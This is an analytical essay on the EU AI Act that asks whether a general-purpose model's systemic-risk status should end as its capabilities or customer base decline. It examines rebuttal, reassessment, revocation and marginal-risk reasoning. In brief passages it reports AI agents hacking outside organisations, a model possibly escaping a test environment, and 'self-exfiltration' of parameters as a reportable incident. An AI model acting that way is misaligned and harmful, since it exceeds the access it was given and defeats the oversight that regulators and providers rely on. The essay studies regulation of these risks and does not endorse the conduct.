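# Whether a general-purpose AI model's systemic-risk status should fall when its capabilities or market availability decline

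## What is systemic-risk status, and what does it require?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Every company that supplies such a model in the EU (a "provider") must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because those models could cause harm on a large scale. A model in this smaller group is called a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or a model with systemic-risk status. The Act has fairly detailed rules on how a model gains this status but little detail on how it loses it.

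Suppose a company released a large language model in early 2025. Training it took 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. By late 2026, stronger rivals have taken most of its customers. The company has compressed the model to run on cheaper hardware, and its new terms of use allow only translation and customer service. It asks the European Commission, which enforces this chapter of the Act, to free it of the extra duties. The model's age, lower running costs, narrower permitted uses and smaller customer base each make it look less dangerous, but whether any of them should end the status depends first on what the status attaches to.

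### The definitions

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and is suitable for building into many other products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before any market release.

Breadth is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a rule of thumb that treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took ten times that amount. The Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it,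 but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

Training compute is the cumulative number of operations used to make the model. The Commission generally counts everything that contributed to the model's capabilities: the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. It excludes tests of the finished model and experiments that only informed the engineers. It allows providers' estimates to be off by up to 30%. Compute serves as a proxy for capabilities, which are harder to observe. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the relevant passage of the Act's preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the Commission is to adjust the threshold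 over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

Systemic-risk status is meant to identify models with high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Because this definition compares a model with the most advanced ones, the required level rises as those improve. A provider with an ageing model will naturally use this to argue that its model no longer qualifies.

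Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products other companies build on it, and then to those products' users. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples: lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over a model that acts autonomously, and discrimination or disinformation at scale.

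Article 3(65) and Recital 111 treat reach differently. Under the article, reach matters only for a risk that already stems from high-impact capabilities. Under the recital, reach can be enough by itself, because a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market due to its reach. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, so the definition in Article 3(65) ought to prevail. However, Article 51, which sets the conditions for the status, also refers to "capabilities or an impact" in its rule on individual decisions, so the recital's reading has some support in the binding text. The difference matters for a company that has lost most of its customers. If capability comes first, a small user base does not affect the second kind of impact, foreseeable harm.

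### Two ways in

Most models with the status will have gained it by presumption, without a decision by any official. Article 51 gives the status to any general-purpose AI model with high-impact capabilities, and it presumes such capabilities once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure in the rule of thumb above. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Because companies plan how much compute they will use before they train, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins, so a provider can give notice before the model exists. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition for the status. A provider that disagrees can send a rebuttal with its notification, but the duties continue while the Commission considers it.

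A model can also gain systemic-risk status through designation, an individual decision by the Commission that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This route is mainly for models below the compute threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel, a body of 60 independent experts, had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. The provider's duties start when it learns of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the compute threshold if the provider failed to report it. In that case the duties apply from the date the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may be fined. A provider whose model was designated for equivalent capabilities or impact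 can later ask for reassessment.

Annex XIII of the Act contains the criteria for designation. In plain words they are:

- the size of the model, counted in parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training);
- the quality or size of its training data;
- its training compute;
- the kinds of input it accepts and output it produces, such as text, sound or images;
- its capabilities, including how autonomously it can act, how well it scales and which tools it can use;
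- the number of businesses that use it;
- the number of end users.

Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, so no single criterion is decisive. A model's capabilities, tools and customers can all change, and its user numbers can collapse within months, but the data and compute already used to train it are fixed. A request for removal that rests on the Annex will therefore always involve some criteria that have not changed.

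### What the extra duties are, and which would end

Article 55 sets out four duties, which the European Commission describes in its published answers to questions about the Guidelines. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Office counts parameter theft and "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own parameters out, as reportable incidents. Finally, the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and attack.

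The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published in July 2025, offers providers a recognised, voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories write a framework that sorts risks into tiers and review it at least once a year. They send the AI Office a report on each model before release and give independent evaluators free access for monitoring afterwards. They report incidents that affect critical infrastructure within two days and keep records of safety work for at least ten years. The Code reduces a few of these tasks for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI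 have signed; Meta has not. Companies that have not signed have the same statutory duties and must prove compliance by other means.

The company in the example hopes to be freed from all of this. The duties in Articles 53 and 54 would stay, because they apply to general-purpose AI models with or without systemic risk.

| Duty | Article | If the status ends |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | 55 | Ends |
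| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55 | Ends |
| Track and report serious incidents | 55 | Ends |
| Secure the model and its infrastructure | 55 | Ends |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | 53 | Remains, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| Inform companies that build on the model | 53 | Remains, unless the open-source exemption applies |
| Maintain a copyright policy | 53 | Remains |
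| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | Remains |
| Appoint an EU representative (providers outside the EU) | 54 | Remains, unless the open-source exemption applies |

A provider whose model loses systemic-risk status would therefore keep its documentation duties but no longer be required to do the safety work. Providers of some open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, would lose most of the documentation duties too. The Act exempts a provider from these duties and from appointing a representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence, earns no money from access to it, and publishes the parameters along with information on architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic-risk status, but it would apply again if the status were removed. The provider would then owe only a copyright policy and a training summary. A mistaken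 removal would also be harder to correct than for a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, because the provider can't recall or update copies that others have downloaded.

A model either has systemic-risk status or does not, but the amount of work the status requires can vary. The European Commission accepts in the Guidelines that measures under Article 55 should be proportionate to the systemic risks. A provider whose model has become less dangerous may therefore be able to do less while the model keeps its status, which weakens the argument that removing the status is the only remedy for an excessive burden.

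### One model from pre-training onwards

Under paragraph 23 of the Commission's Guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the foundational run on a mass of data that builds the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, then does to the model is part of the same lifecycle, whether before release or years after. The company would therefore have difficulty arguing that its compressed model is a new and smaller one that never came near 10^25 FLOP.

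The Commission adopts the broad reading because providers develop models in overlapping steps, with no obvious point at which one model stops and another begins. They may quantise a model (store its parameters at lower numerical precision), distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or merge the parameters of several versions into one. The broad reading also fits providers' duties, since under the Act's preamble they should assess and mitigate risks continuously throughout a model's lifecycle. If each update made a new model, a provider could begin the lifecycle again with every release. It would also have to repeat its notification and paperwork each time, so the broad reading saves providers some work.

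Suppose the company used another 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune the compressed version and recover some of the quality lost in compression. The model's cumulative training compute, which the Act counts, would rise slightly to 3.01 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the model now needs less computing power to answer a question.

It is less clear whether a distilled model counts as separate from its parent model. Paragraph 23 of the Guidelines lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary of a model, which suggests that a distilled model shares its parent's lifecycle. But the annex lets providers exclude the parent's training compute from the distilled model's total. A provider could cite the annex to argue that its distilled model falls below the threshold on its own, and the Commission could cite paragraph 23 in response. The Guidelines do not specify which passage takes precedence.

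Another company that alters the model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, a customer would have to use over 10^25 FLOP, which hardly anyone who compresses a model to save money will do.

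### Where matters stand in late 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require corrective measures up to a recall from the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It was adding 38 people to the AI Office for enforcement, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

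Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle. The company in the example released its model in early 2025, so it is asking for relief from duties whose deadline has not yet arrived. Its compressed version is legally the same model, so it appears to have the same deadline.

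The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions on safety and about twenty got questions on copyright and training data, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. Ten is the best public hint of how many providers have systemic-risk models,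 though she did not describe the figure that way. In October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That case raises the separate question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. There is no public confirmation that it has done so. The European Commission's official page for the provision, *Article 52*, did not link to a list in late October 2026. Neither the Commission nor any established news outlet has confirmed that a model has gained the status by designation or avoided it through a successful rebuttal. Some unattributed web pages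 claim that models have been designated, but those claims deserve no weight without such confirmation.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. This designation can be confused with systemic-risk status, which comes from a different law, the AI Act. The Digital Services Act places stricter duties on online platforms and search engines once they pass 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The decision applies to the ChatGPT service and does not change the status of its underlying models under the AI Act.

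A model may have systemic-risk status even though there are no confirmed designations, because classification by presumption needs no decision. Outsiders therefore cannot check which models have the status. They could also miss a successful rebuttal, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish the list of models but not its reasons for accepting or rejecting a provider's arguments. A company that asks to have the status removed in late 2026 has no published decision to follow.

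## How can a model lose the status under EU law?

Under the AI Act, a model can lose its systemic-risk status through rebuttal, which accompanies the provider's notification, or reassessment, which the provider can request after a designation. Neither procedure fits the most common kind of decline, in which a model gains the status by presumption, keeps it for a year or two and then falls behind. No decisions have been published, so whether such a model can lose the status depends on the wording of Article 52, the Commission's Guidelines and general principles of EU law.

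### Rebuttal

Under Article 52(2), a provider may argue "with its notification" that its model is an exception and does not present systemic risks because of "its specific characteristics". The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated". The notification can be due before training begins, so a provider may have to make these arguments before the model exists.

The European Commission accepts forecasts as evidence. Under paragraph 35 of the Guidelines, the provider should submit whatever it knows about the model's achieved or expected capabilities, including predicted benchmark scores. It might derive these from a scaling analysis, which uses the results of small training runs to predict those of a larger one. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the model's architecture and size, the selection of its training data,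 the tools it is likely to use and how much text it can handle at once.

A provider can contest the presumption directly by arguing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. It might argue this for a video generator that took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train but cannot write code or carry out a plan. The Commission would compare the generator with the most advanced models at the time of notification, looking at benchmark scores and at how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. On compute alone, the generator's provider would have an easier case than the company in the example, whose model used three times the threshold.

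The provider can instead concede that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed, and paragraph 40 rules out the most obvious one, that safeguards keep the risk under control.

In both cases the provider has to supply the evidence, but it is less clear how strong that evidence must be. In paragraph 37, the Commission says it will check whether a provider has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption". The word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52, and it suggests that a close case would fail. However, the Act requires the provider to "demonstrate" that a model presents no systemic risks, which is harder than calling a presumption into question. A provider that lost a close case could argue in court that the Commission had applied the wrong test,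 but it would then have to meet the test in the Act, which may be no easier.

The Commission gives reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, it sends the provider a draft decision and hears the provider's response. The provider can also see the file, subject to confidentiality. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the extra duties continue while the Commission decides.

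If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the model's status is confirmed and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the status and the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. Acceptance is not retroactive, so a provider that skipped its safety evaluations while waiting would still have been in breach.

Acceptance also comes with conditions. The provider must notify the Commission again in any of these cases:

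- a fact on which the decision rests changes substantially;
- the provider learns that such a change is coming;
- it emerges that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

The Commission can then reverse its acceptance. For example, the maker of the video generator would have to notify the Commission again if it later trained the model to write software. The Commission can also designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria, even after accepting the rebuttal.

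### Reassessment

Reassessment is the only procedure in Article 52 designed for changes that occur after a model gains the status. The provider of a designated model may send a "reasoned request" with "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". Because the reasons must be new, the provider cannot use the request to argue that the Commission misjudged the model at the start. That argument belongs in court. A collapse in user numbers or a measured loss of capability could qualify if it happened after the designation. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines define "objective" and "detailed", but the terms presumably require evidence that the Commission can check, rather than the provider's assurance.

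The provider must wait at least six months after the designation before requesting reassessment. The Commission "shall take the request into account and may decide to reassess", so it must consider the request but does not have to reopen the case. If it does, it asks whether the model can still be considered to present systemic risks under the Annex XIII criteria. Because this test concerns the model as it is now, reassessment is better suited to decline than a rebuttal is.

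Suppose another company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the compute threshold, and the Commission designates the model because of its capabilities and many business users. If the company requests reassessment as early as it can and the Commission takes three months to answer, the dates are as follows.

| Date | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Commission designates the model and informs the provider | The extra duties begin |
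| 1 September 2027 | The provider sends its first request | Earliest date, six months after designation |
| 1 December 2027 | The Commission reassesses the model and maintains the designation | No deadline applies |
| 1 June 2028 | The provider sends its next request | Earliest date, six months after the decision to maintain |

The provider must meet the extra duties for fifteen months before it can ask a second time. The second waiting period starts when the Commission decides, so a slow decision also delays the next request. If the Commission took nine months instead of three, it would decide on 1 June 2028 and the provider could not ask again until 1 December 2028.

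Some of the wording favours the provider. The second six-month wait applies only if the Commission has reassessed the model and decided to maintain the designation. If the Commission declined to reassess, say on 1 October 2027, Article 52(5) would not stop the provider from sending a better-documented request the next day. The reasons for a request must also have arisen since the original designation, not since the latest refusal, so in June 2028 the provider could show fifteen months of falling use rather than only the last six. Both points are inferences from the text, and the Guidelines do not address them.

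### The models that reassessment leaves out

Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission designated under Article 52(4), using the Annex XIII criteria. It does not cover models that gained the status by presumption, or models that the Commission designated under Article 52(1) because the provider failed to notify it. The Commission repeats this restriction in paragraph 47 of the Guidelines.

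| How the model gained the status | Chance to object at the start | Procedure for later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption, after the provider notified | Rebuttal | None |
| Designation under Article 52(4) | Right to be heard, under general EU law | Reassessment |
| Designation under Article 52(1), after a failure to notify | Right to be heard, under general EU law | None |

There is a good reason to deny the right to reassessment to providers that failed to notify. Otherwise, a provider could gain that right by concealing its model, while one that reported on time would not.

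Excluding models that gained the status by presumption is harder to justify. Lawmakers may have excluded them because cumulative training compute never falls, so the fact behind the presumption stays true. But compute is only evidence of capabilities, and a model's capabilities can fall, in absolute terms or relative to newer models. Or lawmakers may have expected the Commission to release older models as a group by raising the compute threshold through a delegated act (a measure by which the Commission changes details of a law).

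Because of this gap, similar models can be treated differently. Suppose two companies make similar video generators above the threshold. The Commission rejects the first company's rebuttal. It accepts the second's, but later designates that company's model because businesses have adopted it widely. If both models then decline, only the second company can ask for reassessment.

The company without that right could invoke the principle of equal treatment, which requires EU institutions to treat comparable situations alike unless they have an objective reason not to. The Commission could answer that the company already had a chance to object through the rebuttal. That is a fair answer to a complaint about the original classification, but it does not address changes that nobody could have known about at the time.

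### Could other rules fill the gap?

#### Lapse

The simplest theory is that a model loses the status automatically once it stops meeting the definition. Under Article 51(1), a model has the status if it "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and the Commission writes in paragraph 38 of the Guidelines that the level that counts as high-impact is not fixed. A model that no longer matches the most advanced models would then no longer meet the condition. Article 52(6) gives the theory a little support, because the Commission must keep its list of models with the status up to date, which presumably means removing models as well as adding them.

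The main obstacle to losing the status is the presumption in Article 51(2), because it rests on the model's training compute, which never falls. The Guidelines also suggest that a model doesn't lose the status as soon as its capabilities fall short. Under paragraph 42, a successful rebuttal releases the provider from the obligations that come with the status only when the provider learns of the Commission's decision. That rule would be unnecessary if the status ended automatically.

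The inference that the status lapses is therefore weak for a model that has it by presumption, and a provider that stopped its safety work on that basis would risk a fine. The inference fails for a designated model, because the designation stays in force until the Commission or a court removes it.

#### Late rebuttal

The words "with its notification" strongly suggest that a provider cannot wait until its model has declined to send a rebuttal. A model crosses the compute threshold only once, and the Guidelines describe a renewed notification only after an accepted rebuttal. If the Commission used a delegated act to add another condition that triggers notification, such as a benchmark score, a provider whose model met it would have to notify and could attach a rebuttal.

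The most sympathetic case is a provider that notified the Commission before training, relied on forecasts and then found the finished model much weaker than expected. If the Commission were still considering the original rebuttal, it would struggle to defend ignoring the actual results. If it had already rejected the rebuttal, or the provider had never sent one, Article 52 would not oblige it to consider the late evidence.

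The company in the example may not be late, because its early release gives it until 2 August 2027 to comply with its obligations under the Act. If notification is one of those obligations, as the wording of the transitional rule suggests, and the company has not yet notified, it could first notify the Commission in late 2026 and attach a rebuttal. The Commission would then compare the model with the most advanced models of late 2026 rather than those of early 2025.

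A company that released a similar model in September 2025 would not have this option, because it should have notified at the outset. The Guidelines do not confirm this reading of the transitional rule. The Commission could object that companies get the extra time to prepare to comply, not to choose a favourable date for the comparison.

#### Revocation

Under a settled principle, EU institutions can generally repeal their own decisions for the future, provided they respect legal certainty and the legitimate expectations of those affected. Such expectations are rarely an obstacle when repeal would relieve the company concerned. The Commission could therefore probably end an Article 52(4) designation on its own initiative, and it would not have to observe the six-month waits, which restrict only providers.

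Revocation is much less useful when the status comes from the presumption. If a provider notified the Commission without sending a rebuttal, there is no Commission decision to revoke, because the Act itself gave the model the status. If the Commission designated a model above the threshold because its provider had failed to notify, it could revoke that decision, but the presumption would still apply.

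A provider whose rebuttal was rejected is in a slightly better position, because it can ask the Commission to revoke the rejection and reconsider its arguments with newer evidence. No one has tested whether the Commission may do so, but the possibility gives providers a reason to submit a rebuttal even when they expect it to fail.

#### Review by the EU courts

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provider can ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, to annul a designation or the rejection of a rebuttal. It must normally do so within two months of learning of the decision. The judges examine whether the decision was lawful on the facts as they stood when the Commission made it, so they would not annul a sound designation just because the model lost its customers a year later.

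A provider can also sue the Commission for failing to act, but only where the Commission has a duty to act, and only after calling on it to do so and giving it two months to respond. Article 52(5) requires the Commission to take a reassessment request into account, so a provider could probably challenge complete silence. It could not force a reassessment this way, because reassessment is optional. A provider whose model has the status by presumption is in an even weaker position, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to answer its request for removal.

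Such a provider might get a ruling on the lapse theory by stopping its extra safety work and challenging any resulting fine in court, but it would risk a large fine on an untested argument. It would be safer to keep complying and ask the Commission for a decision, though the Commission may refuse to give one.

### Safeguards as a reason for removal

The company in the example wants credit for its narrower terms of use, but paragraph 40 of the Guidelines is a serious obstacle. Where a provider concedes that its model has high-impact capabilities, the European Commission does not regard existing or planned "mitigations" as "suitable grounds" for excluding the model from the status. It reasons that the model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate. The provider can count the same measures towards its duties under Article 55, so the terms of use could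 help the company meet those duties but would not remove them.

The Guidelines do not define "mitigations" in this paragraph, which leaves room for dispute. Suppose a provider removes virology texts from its training data, and the model never learns the subject. Paragraph 35 treats the selection of training data as information about capabilities, so the provider could argue that the model lacks a capability, while the Commission could call the removal a mitigation. Paragraph 40 applies to providers that concede high-impact capabilities, so a provider does better to argue that its model lacks them. But that argument works only if the model as a whole falls short of the most advanced models, and a model that knows nothing about viruses may still be very good at hacking.

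Paragraph 40 is in the Guidelines' part on rebuttal. The part on reassessment has no equivalent, and a provider could argue that the Commission would have repeated the rule if it wanted it to apply there. But the Commission decides in both procedures whether the model presents systemic risks, and its reasoning for the rule does not depend on which procedure the provider uses. Also, if safeguards could end the status on reassessment, the provider would lose its duty under Article 55 to maintain them, and the risk could return.

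The provider's best reply comes from Annex XIII. Its criteria, which the Guidelines cannot remove from the Act, include the tools a model can use and the number of its users, but not safeguards. If the provider cuts off the model's access to web browsing and limits the model to fifty business customers, those restrictions on use change facts that Article 52(5) requires the Commission to consider in any reassessment.

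The most defensible reading is that the rule in paragraph 40 also applies to safeguards that leave the Annex XIII facts unchanged, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The Commission would have to consider a restriction that changes those facts, but could give it little weight if the provider can quickly reverse it. This is an inference, and it leaves open whether the rule is a good one.

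### What changed in 2026

Lawmakers did not close the gap when they amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, among other changes, but did not amend Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. The European Commission's consolidated text of Article 52, current to 27 July 2026, the day the Omnibus entered into force, shows no amendments.

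The Commission can also adjust the compute threshold and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Updated criteria could change what the Commission examines in a reassessment, but could not extend reassessment to models that have the status by presumption, because Article 52(5) itself sets that limit.

The Omnibus does contain a rule on changed facts, but it applies to AI systems, the finished products, rather than to models. Under the new Article 75b, the AI Office can close an investigation in return for binding commitments from a company, and can reopen it, on request or on its own initiative, after "a material change in any of the facts". The Commission could cite this rule as evidence that lawmakers chose not to add a similar one to Article 52. A provider could reply that the Omnibus dealt with other problems and that lawmakers may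 never have considered the point. Neither argument is conclusive.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets procedural rules for the Commission's evaluations of models and its proceedings for fines. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules give a provider facing a fine at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. They do not cover rebuttal or reassessment, so a provider seeking reassessment still has no timetable.

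The regulation also makes it riskier to rely on the lapse theory. In urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. It can also reopen closed fine proceedings if the model's systemic risks change significantly. That does not help a provider whose model has become safer, because the proceedings decide whether to impose a fine.

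It is unclear whether the Guidelines have changed, because sources date them differently. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives both 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026 as dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), the Danish version of its own page, dates them to 18 July 2025. The content that Mayer Brown describes, including the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb, matches the 2025 text, so the discrepancy is most likely a dating error. A provider should still check for a newer version before relying on a particular paragraph.

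The Commission can amend or withdraw the Guidelines whenever experience or the market requires it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's position changed on several points between the 2025 consultation draft and the final text. A revision could explain how the Commission would treat a late rebuttal, or whether paragraph 40 applies to reassessment. But guidelines can only interpret the Act, so the Parliament and the Council would have to amend Article 52 to give every provider a right to reassessment.

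## Should a model lose the status because newer models have overtaken it?

The company in the example can point to a relative decline in its model's capabilities. Rivals have released much stronger models since early 2025, so a model that once ranked among the best is now ordinary, even though it can do everything it could do before. In an absolute decline, the model itself loses ability, for instance because compression has damaged it. The compressed version may have declined in this way too, but the company would need careful tests to prove it, whereas public rankings already show the relative decline.

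### What the definition compares

The definition of high-impact capabilities helps the company because the required level rises as the most advanced models improve. A model that no longer meets that level probably doesn't lose the status automatically, but the company could argue that the reason for the status no longer applies.

A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which are defined relative to the most advanced models. Read literally, this has the odd result that a model below the required level cannot present a systemic risk. Suppose a model released in 2026 can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and by 2030 the leading models are far more capable in every field. The old model can still guide the amateur, but its help no longer counts as a systemic risk because the model no longer matches the most advanced ones.

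An absolute reading would avoid that result because the status would depend on whether the model can still do whatever made it dangerous. Its supporters could argue that lawmakers did not intend public safety to depend on a ranking. They could also argue that the required level depends on danger and not only on rank, citing paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, where the European Commission expects that level to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve". But the Guidelines are not binding, and Article 3(64) mentions only capabilities and the models to compare them with. The absolute reading is therefore more persuasive as a proposal for changing the law than as an interpretation of it.

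An absolute test could sometimes be more lenient. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to the research institute Epoch AI, about twice the threshold. If GPT-4 could never give an attacker serious help, an absolute test would have excluded it from the start, even while it was the best model in the world.

Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law instead of resolving it, so that "systemic risk" stands in for what regulators do not know. If he is right, it makes some sense for the status to depend on how a model compares with newer ones, because the newest models are the least understood and regulators learn about a model as people use it. But this does not justify removing the status from an old model that regulators have learned is dangerous.

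### How far behind is far enough?

Article 3(64) does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced" or how close to them a model must come. The answer matters greatly for older models because the best models keep improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In its September 2026 figures, the best score rose from 142.7 for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

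If only the best model counted, hardly any model would keep the status for long. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later, and by 23 April 2026 four more models had each set a new record. Reassigning the status after every record would be unworkable, so the Commission has to include models that score somewhat below the leader.

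When an ageing model loses the status depends on how wide that margin is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reasonable stand-in for the company's model, since Anthropic released it in February 2025 and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. It scored 142.0.

| Margin allowed below the best model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet was outside the margin by | Time since its release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 (147.3) | Under 2 months |
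| 10 points | 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | Almost 9 months |
| 15 points | 5 March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | Just over 12 months |

By September 2026 the gap had grown to 25 points, so the company's model would probably be outside any of these margins. A narrow margin would also cause disputes over measurement. Epoch's uncertainty range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 139.5 to 148.5, is wider than the five-point margin.

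The index measures general ability, not danger, so a model can be 25 points behind the leader and still be able to do the one thing that worried regulators. A low score can show that other models have overtaken it, but whether it is safe to end the extra duties depends on how much the older model adds to the risk.

### What does an overtaken model add?

The case for ending the status is based on marginal risk, the harm that a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a criminal can get equal or better help elsewhere, supervising the older model prevents very little harm. The AI Office also has limited staff, and officials who spend time on a model from early 2025 have less time for one released last month, whose abilities nobody has fully explored. If models can never lose the status, the list of models to supervise will also grow every year.

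The argument against removing the status is that an old model's help to an attacker does not shrink when a better model appears. If the company's model could guide an amateur through making a virus in 2025, it can still do so in 2027. Marginal risk can also be a misleading measure when every provider relies on it. Suppose ten companies have models of similar ability, and each argues that its own adds no risk because the other nine are available. Each argument is correct on its own, but if the Commission accepts all ten, it supervises none of the models and the attack becomes easy.

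An old model can become less dangerous in absolute terms if defences improve. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* reports that Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, partly to give cybersecurity systems time to adapt. Newer models can also reduce the danger from older ones, because a model that can find a flaw in software can help to repair it. Once users have installed the repair, older models can no longer exploit that flaw on their systems.

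A software update can't protect people from a virus. A vaccine may take years to develop, and a better chatbot doesn't protect anyone in the meantime. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to its danger. A better test, for each serious risk, is whether defences have caught up with what the model can do.

#### When the newer model is closed and guarded

Marginal risk depends on which models an attacker can obtain, not on the best model in existence. Suppose the company's model, without safeguards, completes 40% of the tasks in a test of hacking skill. A rival's new closed model completes 80%, and the best open-weight model completes 25%. The rival checks its customers and blocks requests for hacking, so criminals cannot use its model to hack.

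If the company stopped its safety work, criminals could get a model that completes 40% of the tasks, compared with 25% for the best model they could get before. The company's model would add 15 percentage points to what criminals can do, even though it is 40 points behind the leader. A more capable rival doesn't reduce the older model's marginal risk if that rival is closed and well guarded.

The company could reply that safeguards sometimes fail and that some criminals will get help from the rival's model anyway. That is true, but the company's argument then depends on the rival's safeguards failing. The rival may also have those safeguards partly because the AI Act requires it to mitigate systemic risks. It would be strange to release one provider from that duty on the assumption that another performs it badly.

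#### When the newer model is open-weight

The argument for removal is much better if the stronger model is open-weight. Suppose a new open-weight model completes 45% of the hacking tasks. Anyone can download it and train it further to remove its safeguards. A criminal would have little reason to use the company's model, which completes fewer tasks and runs on servers where the company can watch for misuse. As far as that test can measure, the company's model would add nothing to what criminals can already do.

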